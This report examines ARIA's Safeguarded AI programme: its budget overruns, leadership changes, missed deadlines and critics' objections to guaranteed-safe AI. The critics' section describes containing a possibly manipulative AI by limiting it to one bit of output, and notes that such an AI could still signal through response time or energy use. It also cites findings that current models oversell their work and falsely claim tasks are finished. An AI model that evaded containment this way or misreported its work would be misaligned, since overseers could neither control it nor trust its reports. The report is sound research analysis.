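| Social integration, second phase | 1.0 | 1.0 | None | | Not yet open |
| Machine learning, first phase | 1.0 | 1.0 | | "A handful" (up to 5 expected) | Finished in 2025 |
| Machine learning, second phase | 18.0 | 0 | None | 1 planned | Cancelled |
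| Cyber-physical, first phase | 5.4 | 5.4 | £460,000 to York | 9 (about 10 expected) | At least one project still running |
| Cyber-physical, second phase | 8.2 or 8.4 | 0 | None | 2 to 4 planned | Cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 22.0 (20.0 offered) | £22m | 8 (3 to 6 Blue Teams and a Red Team expected) | Under way, and open to more Blue Teams |
| **Total** | **56.6 or 56.8** | **70.4** | | | |

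The original plan fits the £59 million budget and leaves a little over £2 million, about 4%, which could have paid for workshops or the programme's running costs. After the changes, the public figures add up to £11.4 million more than the budget.

The competitions already added up to more than the budget when Ammann opened the cybersecurity call in May 2026. She offered £20 million, but the other competitions, including the extra money for Tooling, add up to £48.4 million, which would have left £10.6 million. In her thesis that month, she wrote that Technical Area 1 was fully funded and that Applications still had money to allocate, but she did not say how much.

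Several explanations are possible, and the public documents don't settle which is right:

- ARIA may have raised the programme's budget without changing the headline figure. According to ARIA's *Funding*, its programmes cost between £10 million and £100 million each, so £70 million would not be unusual.
- The earlier competitions may have cost less than ARIA offered. They would have had to come in almost a quarter below the announced sums to make room for the cybersecurity projects.
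- Some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity in the end. Tooling would then have gained only about £6.6 million, which conflicts with Ammann's account in May.
- Part of the £22 million may come from another ARIA budget or from outside.
- The £22 million may be the most that ARIA could pay under the contracts, with some of it depending on progress.

The gap may also be larger than £11.4 million. The Red Team's contract adds £2–3 million if the eight projects do not include it, and each additional Blue Team would add about £2.5–3.5 million.

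The three Oxford theory awards range from £85,000 for Yoshida's project to £682,000 for Staton's, which the University of Oxford corrected from £480,000. Together they equal 29% of the £3.5 million offered for the first year. If ARIA kept to that limit, awards to the other 19 teams averaged about £130,000. ARIA may have spent more, because it funded 22 teams when it had expected at most 16, or Staton's award may cover more than one year.

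There is also no open call for the £18 million that ARIA moved to Tooling. ARIA's list of past calls has none for it, and ARIA says it chose its funded projects from people who applied to the earlier calls. The money therefore probably went to existing teams or earlier applicants. ARIA allowed for this in its 2025 call for the back end and interface, which said that teams might expand their work after passing their twelve-month review. Those reviews were due around June 2026, but Ammann described the money as committed in May, so ARIA may have held some reviews early or made some of the money conditional on the results.

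The move nominally raised Technical Area 1's budget from £24 million to £42 million, nearly twice what the cybersecurity projects share. Most of the programme's money therefore still goes to work that depends on the theory and tools working together, although the cybersecurity projects now get more publicity.

### New people in charge

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI and led it from the start. Before joining ARIA, he co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as a software engineer at Twitter. By the end of April 2026, he had become the programme's Technical Advisor. ARIA said that he had decided on the change himself after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations.

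Ammann had worked on the programme as Technical Specialist since before it began, and ARIA said she had "effectively been running" it alongside Dalrymple. She had taken part in the conversation that led to the cancellation of the machine-learning area. The change of director was therefore less of a break than it might seem from the new thesis. ARIA had already explained the largest change of plan in November 2025, while Dalrymple was still in charge.

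At the handover, ARIA promised to hire a new Technical Specialist. Its team page now lists Agustín Martínez Suñé as Science and Technology Lead, which may be the same job under another title. He was previously a researcher at Oxford and works on formal verification and machine learning, so his background suits both the tools and the cybersecurity projects.

It is unclear whether Yoshua Bengio is still Scientific Director. In the spring and summer of 2025 his task was to advise teams preparing bids for the machine-learning grant, but that task ended with the competition. ARIA's team page listed no Scientific Director in November 2026, but this is weak evidence that he has left, because it also omitted Ammann, who runs the programme.

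ARIA also changed chief executives during the programme. Ilan Gur, the first, led the agency when it launched Safeguarded AI and when Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning competition. Kathleen Fisher had succeeded him by the time Ammann was appointed, and she interviewed Ammann and Dalrymple at that time about the programme's progress and plans.

Fisher knows the programme's new subject, cybersecurity, unusually well. She led HACMS, the DARPA project that produced the verified helicopter software, and a paper she co-wrote about it in 2017 is on Ammann's reading list. The change of subject does not appear to have started with her, since Dalrymple was already proposing a verified firewall in November 2025 and ARIA attributed the change to faster progress in AI. Her background probably made the new direction easier to approve, and as chief executive she can judge the work herself.

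### From one opportunity space to another

Safeguarded AI began in ARIA's Mathematics for Safe AI opportunity space (in full, "Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI"). Ammann's thesis still placed it there in May 2026, but by August ARIA had moved it to another opportunity space, Trust Everything, Everywhere. The Innovate UK Business Connect listing for the October round of cybersecurity applications still used the old opportunity space name.

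The move puts Safeguarded AI beside Scaling Trust, a £49.8 million programme directed by Alex Obadia. Scaling Trust funds tools that let AI agents deal securely with one another when they cannot trust their surroundings, for example when two companies' agents negotiate a contract. It also funds research that turns evidence from security tests into provable guarantees, which is close to Safeguarded AI's aim for software.

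The two programmes' work could therefore be complementary. A Blue Team might prove that an agent can use only the files it has permission for, while a Scaling Trust team works out how that agent should negotiate with another person's agent. Scaling Trust also offers grants of £200,000 to £2 million for open-source components, including ones for verification, and up to £3 million for fundamental research. Some Safeguarded AI teams might apply for these grants when their present contracts end. ARIA has not described such an arrangement, though, and the old space's theme of modelling the physical world fits less well under the new heading.

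### The deadlines

ARIA's calls for the machine-learning area included a timetable for the whole programme, with one area's results feeding into the next. The table combines that timetable with dates from the other calls and Ammann's thesis.

| What ARIA planned | Source of the date | Planned date | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell theory applicants the results | ARIA, spring 2024 | 10 July 2024 | 22 teams funded |
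| Start cyber-physical projects | Call of August 2024 | November or December 2024 | The Birmingham project began on 27 January 2025 |
| Choose the machine-learning organisation | Call of June 2025 | 17 November 2025 | Cancelled; ARIA gave its reasons on 28 November 2025 |
| Finish the first cyber-physical phase | Call of August 2024 | End of March 2026 | SAGEflex ended on 26 May 2026 |
| Get the machine-learning organisation's approval for the tools' requirements | Calls of April and June 2025 | May 2026 | The organisation never existed |
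| Review the tool teams | Call of February 2025 | About June 2026 | HASH was planning its next year of work |
| Choose 2 to 4 cyber-physical applications | Calls of April and June 2025 | July 2026 | Cancelled |
| Complete the definition of the modelling language | Calls of 2024 and 2025 | September 2026 | Research papers, but no single definition |
| Start cybersecurity projects | Call of May 2026 | 1 September 2026 | Eight projects announced in late November |
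| Open the second social integration call | Call of October 2024 | Around late 2026 | Not among ARIA's open calls in late November |
| Finish the tools and hand over the code | Calls of April and June 2025 | August or September 2027 | Separate programs at different stages |
| Finish the cybersecurity projects | Call of May 2026 | End of November 2027 | Short descriptions of the projects |
| Deliver cyber-physical products or pilots | Calls of April and June 2025 | End of 2027 | Funding cancelled; HASH has planned pilots |
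| End the programme | Ammann's thesis | End of 2027 | No change |
| See an operator use a safeguarded system (a stretch goal) | Call of August 2024 | By 2028 | None yet |

The cyber-physical projects began and ended roughly two months behind schedule, a minor delay for research contracts of that length.

The plan for 2026 went much worse, with none of ARIA's three milestones for the year met in public as planned. Two were dropped along with the competitions they belonged to. The third was to give the software teams a definition of the modelling language in September so that they could implement it. The theorists may have shared a draft privately, but the teams could not build a common system around a definition that was still changing.

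The back-end teams now have about nine months left, less than the year ARIA allowed for implementing the complete definition. The interface contracts run until about the start of December 2027, although ARIA's timetable had both sets of teams finishing by September. The interface teams could spend the extra three months adapting to whatever back end exists by then.

The end date has also moved earlier. In August 2024 ARIA told cyber-physical applicants that the programme would last four years. Ammann's dates, mid-2024 to the end of 2027, make it about three and a half. The extra six months would help teams trying to put verified systems into service, because operators of power grids and drug factories rarely adopt new software quickly.

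### Whether 2027 brings another call

In May, Ammann left open whether progress would justify another call for applications in 2027, perhaps beyond cybersecurity. A 2027 call would be difficult to fit in unless ARIA extends the programme.

ARIA planned 104 days between the opening of the cybersecurity competition's call and the start of work, which is fast for public research funding. If it opened a new call on 4 January 2027 and moved as quickly, teams would start in mid-April and have about seven and a half months before the end of November, enough for four of the Blue Teams' eight-week cycles. That might be enough for a team verifying software. But the cyber-physical teams had up to 15 months in their first phase just to understand their customers, find data and write test problems, so a new team in medicine or energy could hardly start from nothing and finish by December.

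A call in 2027 would probably favour people the programme has funded before, because HASH and some other teams already have models. ARIA could also offer these teams extensions without a competition, as it said it was considering for a few of the cyber-physical teams.

Even the existing cybersecurity call has little time left. Ammann planned to review new applications about once a month until early 2027, but ARIA now reviews them once a quarter. In early December it had not yet set dates for the next batch. The shortest project in her call was ten months, so it would have to start by the end of January to finish in November. In the first round, the planned start was two months after the application deadline. A team in the next batch would therefore probably not start before February, and would need either a shorter project or a later end date.

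According to public figures, ARIA has already promised more than £59 million, so a further call would need either savings from earlier competitions or a larger budget. ARIA could also use the £1 million it set aside for studying the programme's effects on society, if it no longer intends to open that call, but this would not pay for even one Blue Team.

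## What critics and official reviewers have said

Few outsiders have written about how ARIA spends the programme's money. Most published criticism is about the idea of guaranteed safe AI, and much of it appeared before any team had results. The fullest critique, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), criticises both the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues and a proposal by two of its co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, for machines that provably cannot do harm.

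Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a shorter case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool used by about a million programmers, and turned down an offer to co-author the 2024 paper. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answered both critics in early 2025, about a year before she became director. She argued that the approach deserved serious investment but did not claim it was sure to work.

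### Viruses, brains and chatbots

Dickson's best examples come from biology. Laboratories already use machines that make DNA to order, and Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to come with a proof that they cannot make anything dangerous. Dickson thinks this is out of reach:

1. Engineers would first have to tell which sequences are harmful.
2. For a new virus, the only precise way to do that is to simulate the virus in a complete human body over several years.
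3. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one cell for 20 minutes of its life. They chose a "minimal cell" of 2 billion atoms because a human cell was too hard.
4. A human body has about 36 trillion cells.
5. The simulation would also need detailed starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of one human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and people still had to correct the map by hand.

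Simulating every cell in a body for a year would take nearly a billion billion times as much work as the Illinois simulation, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one.

Ammann thinks Dickson asks for more precision than safety needs, because a model can be sound without being exact. The proof for the water tank, for example, allowed for both possible draws without predicting either. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells for any pair that could let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 human ones, that would take 30,000 small calculations, each about a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies.

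Determining whether a virus can enter a cell is much easier than determining what it does once inside, but the check covers only infection and not other kinds of harm. Dickson points out that someone could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The result would also be only an estimate unless each of the 30,000 calculations had a reliable limit on its error.

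Commenting on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a proof that doesn't have to cover the biology. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. They have a much better chance of proving that, but the board would have to judge each new sequence without a proof.

People are harder to model than viruses. Dickson says a modeller can't know whose minds to include, because a chatbot's answer might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She would use it where the science is solid and small errors don't grow out of control, as in grids and supply chains.

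However, she also wanted it to contain AI systems that might be able to manipulate the people who talk to them. One commenter asked how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology. Ammann's post suggests avoiding the need for one by requiring the AI to prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI can then only give that solution or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter noted that the AI could still send signals through its response time or energy use. The method also works only for tasks with a single provable answer, and Ammann does not say how much valuable work that covers.

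ARIA ran its trials on problems such as grids and medicine supply chains, not on Dickson's hardest cases. HASH still had trouble getting data from companies, which fits Dickson's point that data can be the hardest part of modelling. Without a second phase, the programme will probably end without showing whether a certified controller can run a real grid. Dickson's objection still holds for disease and persuasion, and nobody has yet answered it with a working example in engineering.

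### Saying what harm is

Even with a good model, somebody has to state what the system must avoid. Dickson doubts that anyone can define misinformation well enough for a proof, because even a genuine photograph can mislead when posted out of context. Ammann also quotes the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". Dietterich argues that a proof would need a perfect measure of our own ignorance, including our ignorance of events nobody has imagined.

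Ammann replies that engineers don't need to write down everything people value. They can list the states that a particular system must not enter and specify good performance separately. She adds that if a system has a backup controller, engineers need to prove only that the backup can always recover, but somebody still has to say which states count as recovered.

Her better argument is that people can inspect a written specification and at least point to the line they object to. When developers train a model on a list of principles, nobody can tell exactly how those principles affect what it does.

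Dickson also accused supporters of promising a failure rate of 0%. Martínez Suñé, who has since joined the programme's staff, replied that a specification may include a probability of harm. This correction is fair, but Dickson had already observed that a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen is much less reassuring than a guarantee of never making one. A 1% risk might be acceptable for spoiling a vaccine shipment but not for releasing smallpox.

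Specifications can be wrong even in software, where every term can have an exact meaning. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a 2024 paper found ten specification bugs in real software libraries, including an Amazon encryption library. Even so, it is far easier to write a rule that a laptop whose access has been revoked must not reach a water pump than a rule against misleading voters. The objection is strongest where people disagree about what counts as harm, and better proof tools won't settle that disagreement.

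### A proof about a model

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail because of its own bugs. Dickson stresses that the proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If proofs removed all of the software risk, the failure rate would fall only from 50% to 40%.

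Dickson adds that no car or drone comes with a proof that it won't crash. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, Dickson argues, so somebody would probably be selling one if it were practical.

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because a sceptic who doubted that the AI was safe must now be convinced that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that listing the threats directly might be a better use of the effort, and also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large to verify. Ammann agrees that large models are too large to verify, but the gatekeeper plan was to verify a controller or a proposed action, not the large AI that produced it.

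Ammann also agrees that the guarantee applies to a model, but repeats the 2024 paper's reply that a model at least makes its assumptions explicit. She would add a runtime monitor in case those assumptions fail. She cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. Its designers could not model the bat's soft rubber exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most human players. This shows that a rough model can be useful, but it is weak evidence for guarantees because the approximation had no proven limit on its error.

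Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but replied that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because the proof shows only that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether the model is right. But the criticism of the word "guaranteed" is fair. A supporter of the approach also called "guaranteed-safe" a misnomer for one layer of protection among several.

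Hatfield-Dodds has also bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 on a physical test case. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a proof that it can't be picked and made at least three copies of it.

ARIA's turn to software partly answers this objection, because engineers can describe a processor far more exactly than a road or a patient. But as with the Mars missions, removing flaws in code would prevent only some of the losses, since by Ammann's own estimate most of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't exploit such flaws.

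### Rivals and customers

Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep beating explicitly written software at the tasks it does best, so companies would go on using it for those tasks and the risks would remain. Restricting AI to answering questions would not help for long, because a user could ask it for the best next action, send the answer to a robot and repeat.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) suggests using a neural network to write verified code, then deploying the code instead of the network. He conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger share of their knowledge as code. If so, verified systems would lag behind the networks by less and less. Ammann makes a more practical economic argument that developers can reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI model, which lowers the cost per model.

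The programme has not yet shown how a certified controller compares with an uncertified one. In software, the gains from verification sometimes make up for the effort. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reports that Amazon's engineers found that fixing the bugs revealed by verification often made programs faster. Proofs also gave them the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

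Even good verified software may find few users. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for securing web traffic, but the unverified OpenSSL remains much more popular. One reason is that developers would have to rewrite their applications to use miTLS. Browser makers had a more minor complaint about HACL*, a verified encryption library, whose machine-generated code did not match the style of the rest of Firefox. The maintainers of a free library also do the work of verifying it, while the benefits go to everyone who uses it.

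The critics were right about the gatekeeper, because the 2024 plan needed AI companies to do much more than install a library, and ARIA no longer expects them to go along with it. But the critics were too pessimistic about proofs, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published large software proofs in the autumn of 2026 without an international agreement pushing them to do so.

### Whether the work comes in time

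Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would get better at finding proofs, but argued that modelling and specification were the harder part. Human experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, Dickson wrote, and the first artificial general intelligences would be about as good as a human expert, so even a large number of them might not finish the work soon. If the work had to wait for superintelligence, it would come too late to make superintelligence safe.

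Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" in early 2025, meaning a product advertised before it exists. Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that supporters pointed to narrow, well-understood domains when asked if the approach was feasible, but to the dangers of the most advanced AI when asked why it mattered. One defender replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old, and that projects funded by ARIA and others would be the test.

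As evidence, Ammann said at the time that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, to solving 63% within a year. She expected assistants for writing world models to follow, like those programmers already had for writing code.

Proof search has since outrun most forecasts. The essay on cyber resilience estimated that the effort of proving grows with the square of a program's length. seL4 has about 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years, so a program of 100,000 lines would take

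20 × (100,000 ÷ 10,000)² = 2,000 person-years.

The essay's author thought that AI would most plausibly make the work 3 to 10 times faster over the next few years, which would still leave at least 200 person-years. One suggested target, zlib, has 55,000 lines and would take about 600 person-years without AI by the same formula. Claude has since verified the Linux kernel's version of zlib.

As far as the programme's results show, modelling has not sped up as proving has, so Dickson's distinction between the two has held up well. His claim that only superintelligence could overcome the modelling problem is still untested. The gatekeepers would have come too late, and Dalrymple told ARIA that shorter timelines were one reason for turning to software.

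### What Dalrymple thinks now

Dalrymple's views have changed more than the programme has. In January 2026, while still its director, he told *The Guardian* that time to prepare for the risks of advanced AI was running out. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he expected AI to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026. In February, METR estimated that AI could already complete software tasks that take people more than a working day, with a 50% success rate.

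Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that in the same month he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The warning and the lower estimate are compatible, because he has become more optimistic about the values that models learn, not about how well society has prepared.

He explained the change in a written dialogue with Gabriel Alfour, a sceptic. He wrote that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, frontier models had "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", meaning that they had thoroughly understood a concept that any capable learner would arrive at. He used to think that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without learning any morality, as the game-playing program AlphaZero seemed to show. He still thinks this is possible, but now believes that the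 most efficient way to train a good strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent.

In davidad and Alfour's *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, davidad thought it would be good for models to improve themselves without supervision. But he wanted them to have a more robust morality, one that users can't talk them out of, before they gain superhuman powers of persuasion.

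Others found Dalrymple's new view hard to accept. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that Dalrymple seemed to have changed his mind mostly by talking to models for thousands of hours. He took this to mean that either alignment is basically solved or the models have fooled an expert. He later added Dalrymple's own words in case his summary did not do Dalrymple justice. Another participant doubted that any evidence from current models could show that their good behaviour would last if developers changed how they build AI.

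Full-time alignment researchers are also more cautious. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on difficult tasks. These faults matter most when AI helps write world models, because a proof kernel can't catch them there.

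Dalrymple set out a new purpose for formal methods in July 2026, after he stepped back to become an adviser. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he now thinks the world will not coordinate to use AI safely, and blames China's crash programme to overcome its shortage of chips. He expects rogue AI systems, but also many aligned ones that could cooperate because "every good AI is good in the same way". He thinks the aligned systems could use formal tools to prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition.

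His 2024 game model leads to the same pessimism about an agreement if one replaces its 50% chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI with his new upper estimate of 8%. Under his most favourable assumptions about safe AI, the scores become:

| What the two rivals do | Score with a 50% chance of catastrophe | Score with an 8% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose safety | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| One breaks the agreement (score for the one who breaks it) | 0.51 | 0.91 |
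| Both choose mainstream AI | 0.28 | 0.51 |

This is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each rival gains by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept the agreement. In the 2024 version, rivals who trusted each other had a reason to cooperate, but here they would need some way to enforce the deal. Few people who build AI would put the danger high enough to change this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and a rival does better by keeping the agreement only if the chance is above about 34%.

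### Who checks the spending

No independent evaluation of Safeguarded AI is public. The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts each year, but it checks whether the figures are right and the spending was proper, not whether a particular programme was worth the money. Neither it nor a parliamentary committee appears to have published an assessment of Safeguarded AI.

The public can't easily scrutinise the programme either, because ARIA is outside the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from most public bodies. The government argued that requests would burden a small agency. So nobody can use the Act to make ARIA explain why the sums it has announced exceed the programme's £59 million budget, or disclose what it concluded when it reviewed the software teams. The Act does cover universities such as Oxford and York, and the government department that funds ARIA,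 but not private companies such as HASH.

*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 7 September 2026) reported that Clifford, ARIA's founding chair, had stepped down after an MP raised a conflict of interest over his new job at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, said "questions remain". Clifford said he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work.

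The concern was reasonable for Safeguarded AI in particular. The cybersecurity teams may spend a large part of their grants on computing, and some of that money could go to Anthropic, which also publishes proofs of the kind ARIA funds. However, ARIA's Programme Directors choose the projects, and Ammann had opened the cybersecurity call more than three months before Clifford resigned.

Press coverage has mostly been about Dalrymple's warnings and the mathematics, with little about results or value for money. An evaluator would also have to decide which goals to judge the programme by. ARIA presents its willingness to redirect programmes as a strength, and its deputy chief executive, Pippy James, says that "the enemy of ARIA is stasis". That is a sensible attitude to risky research, but it is hard to hold a director to goals that the director can replace halfway through.

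The Red Team for the cybersecurity projects comes closest to being an outside examiner, but ARIA pays it and has not promised to publish its reports.
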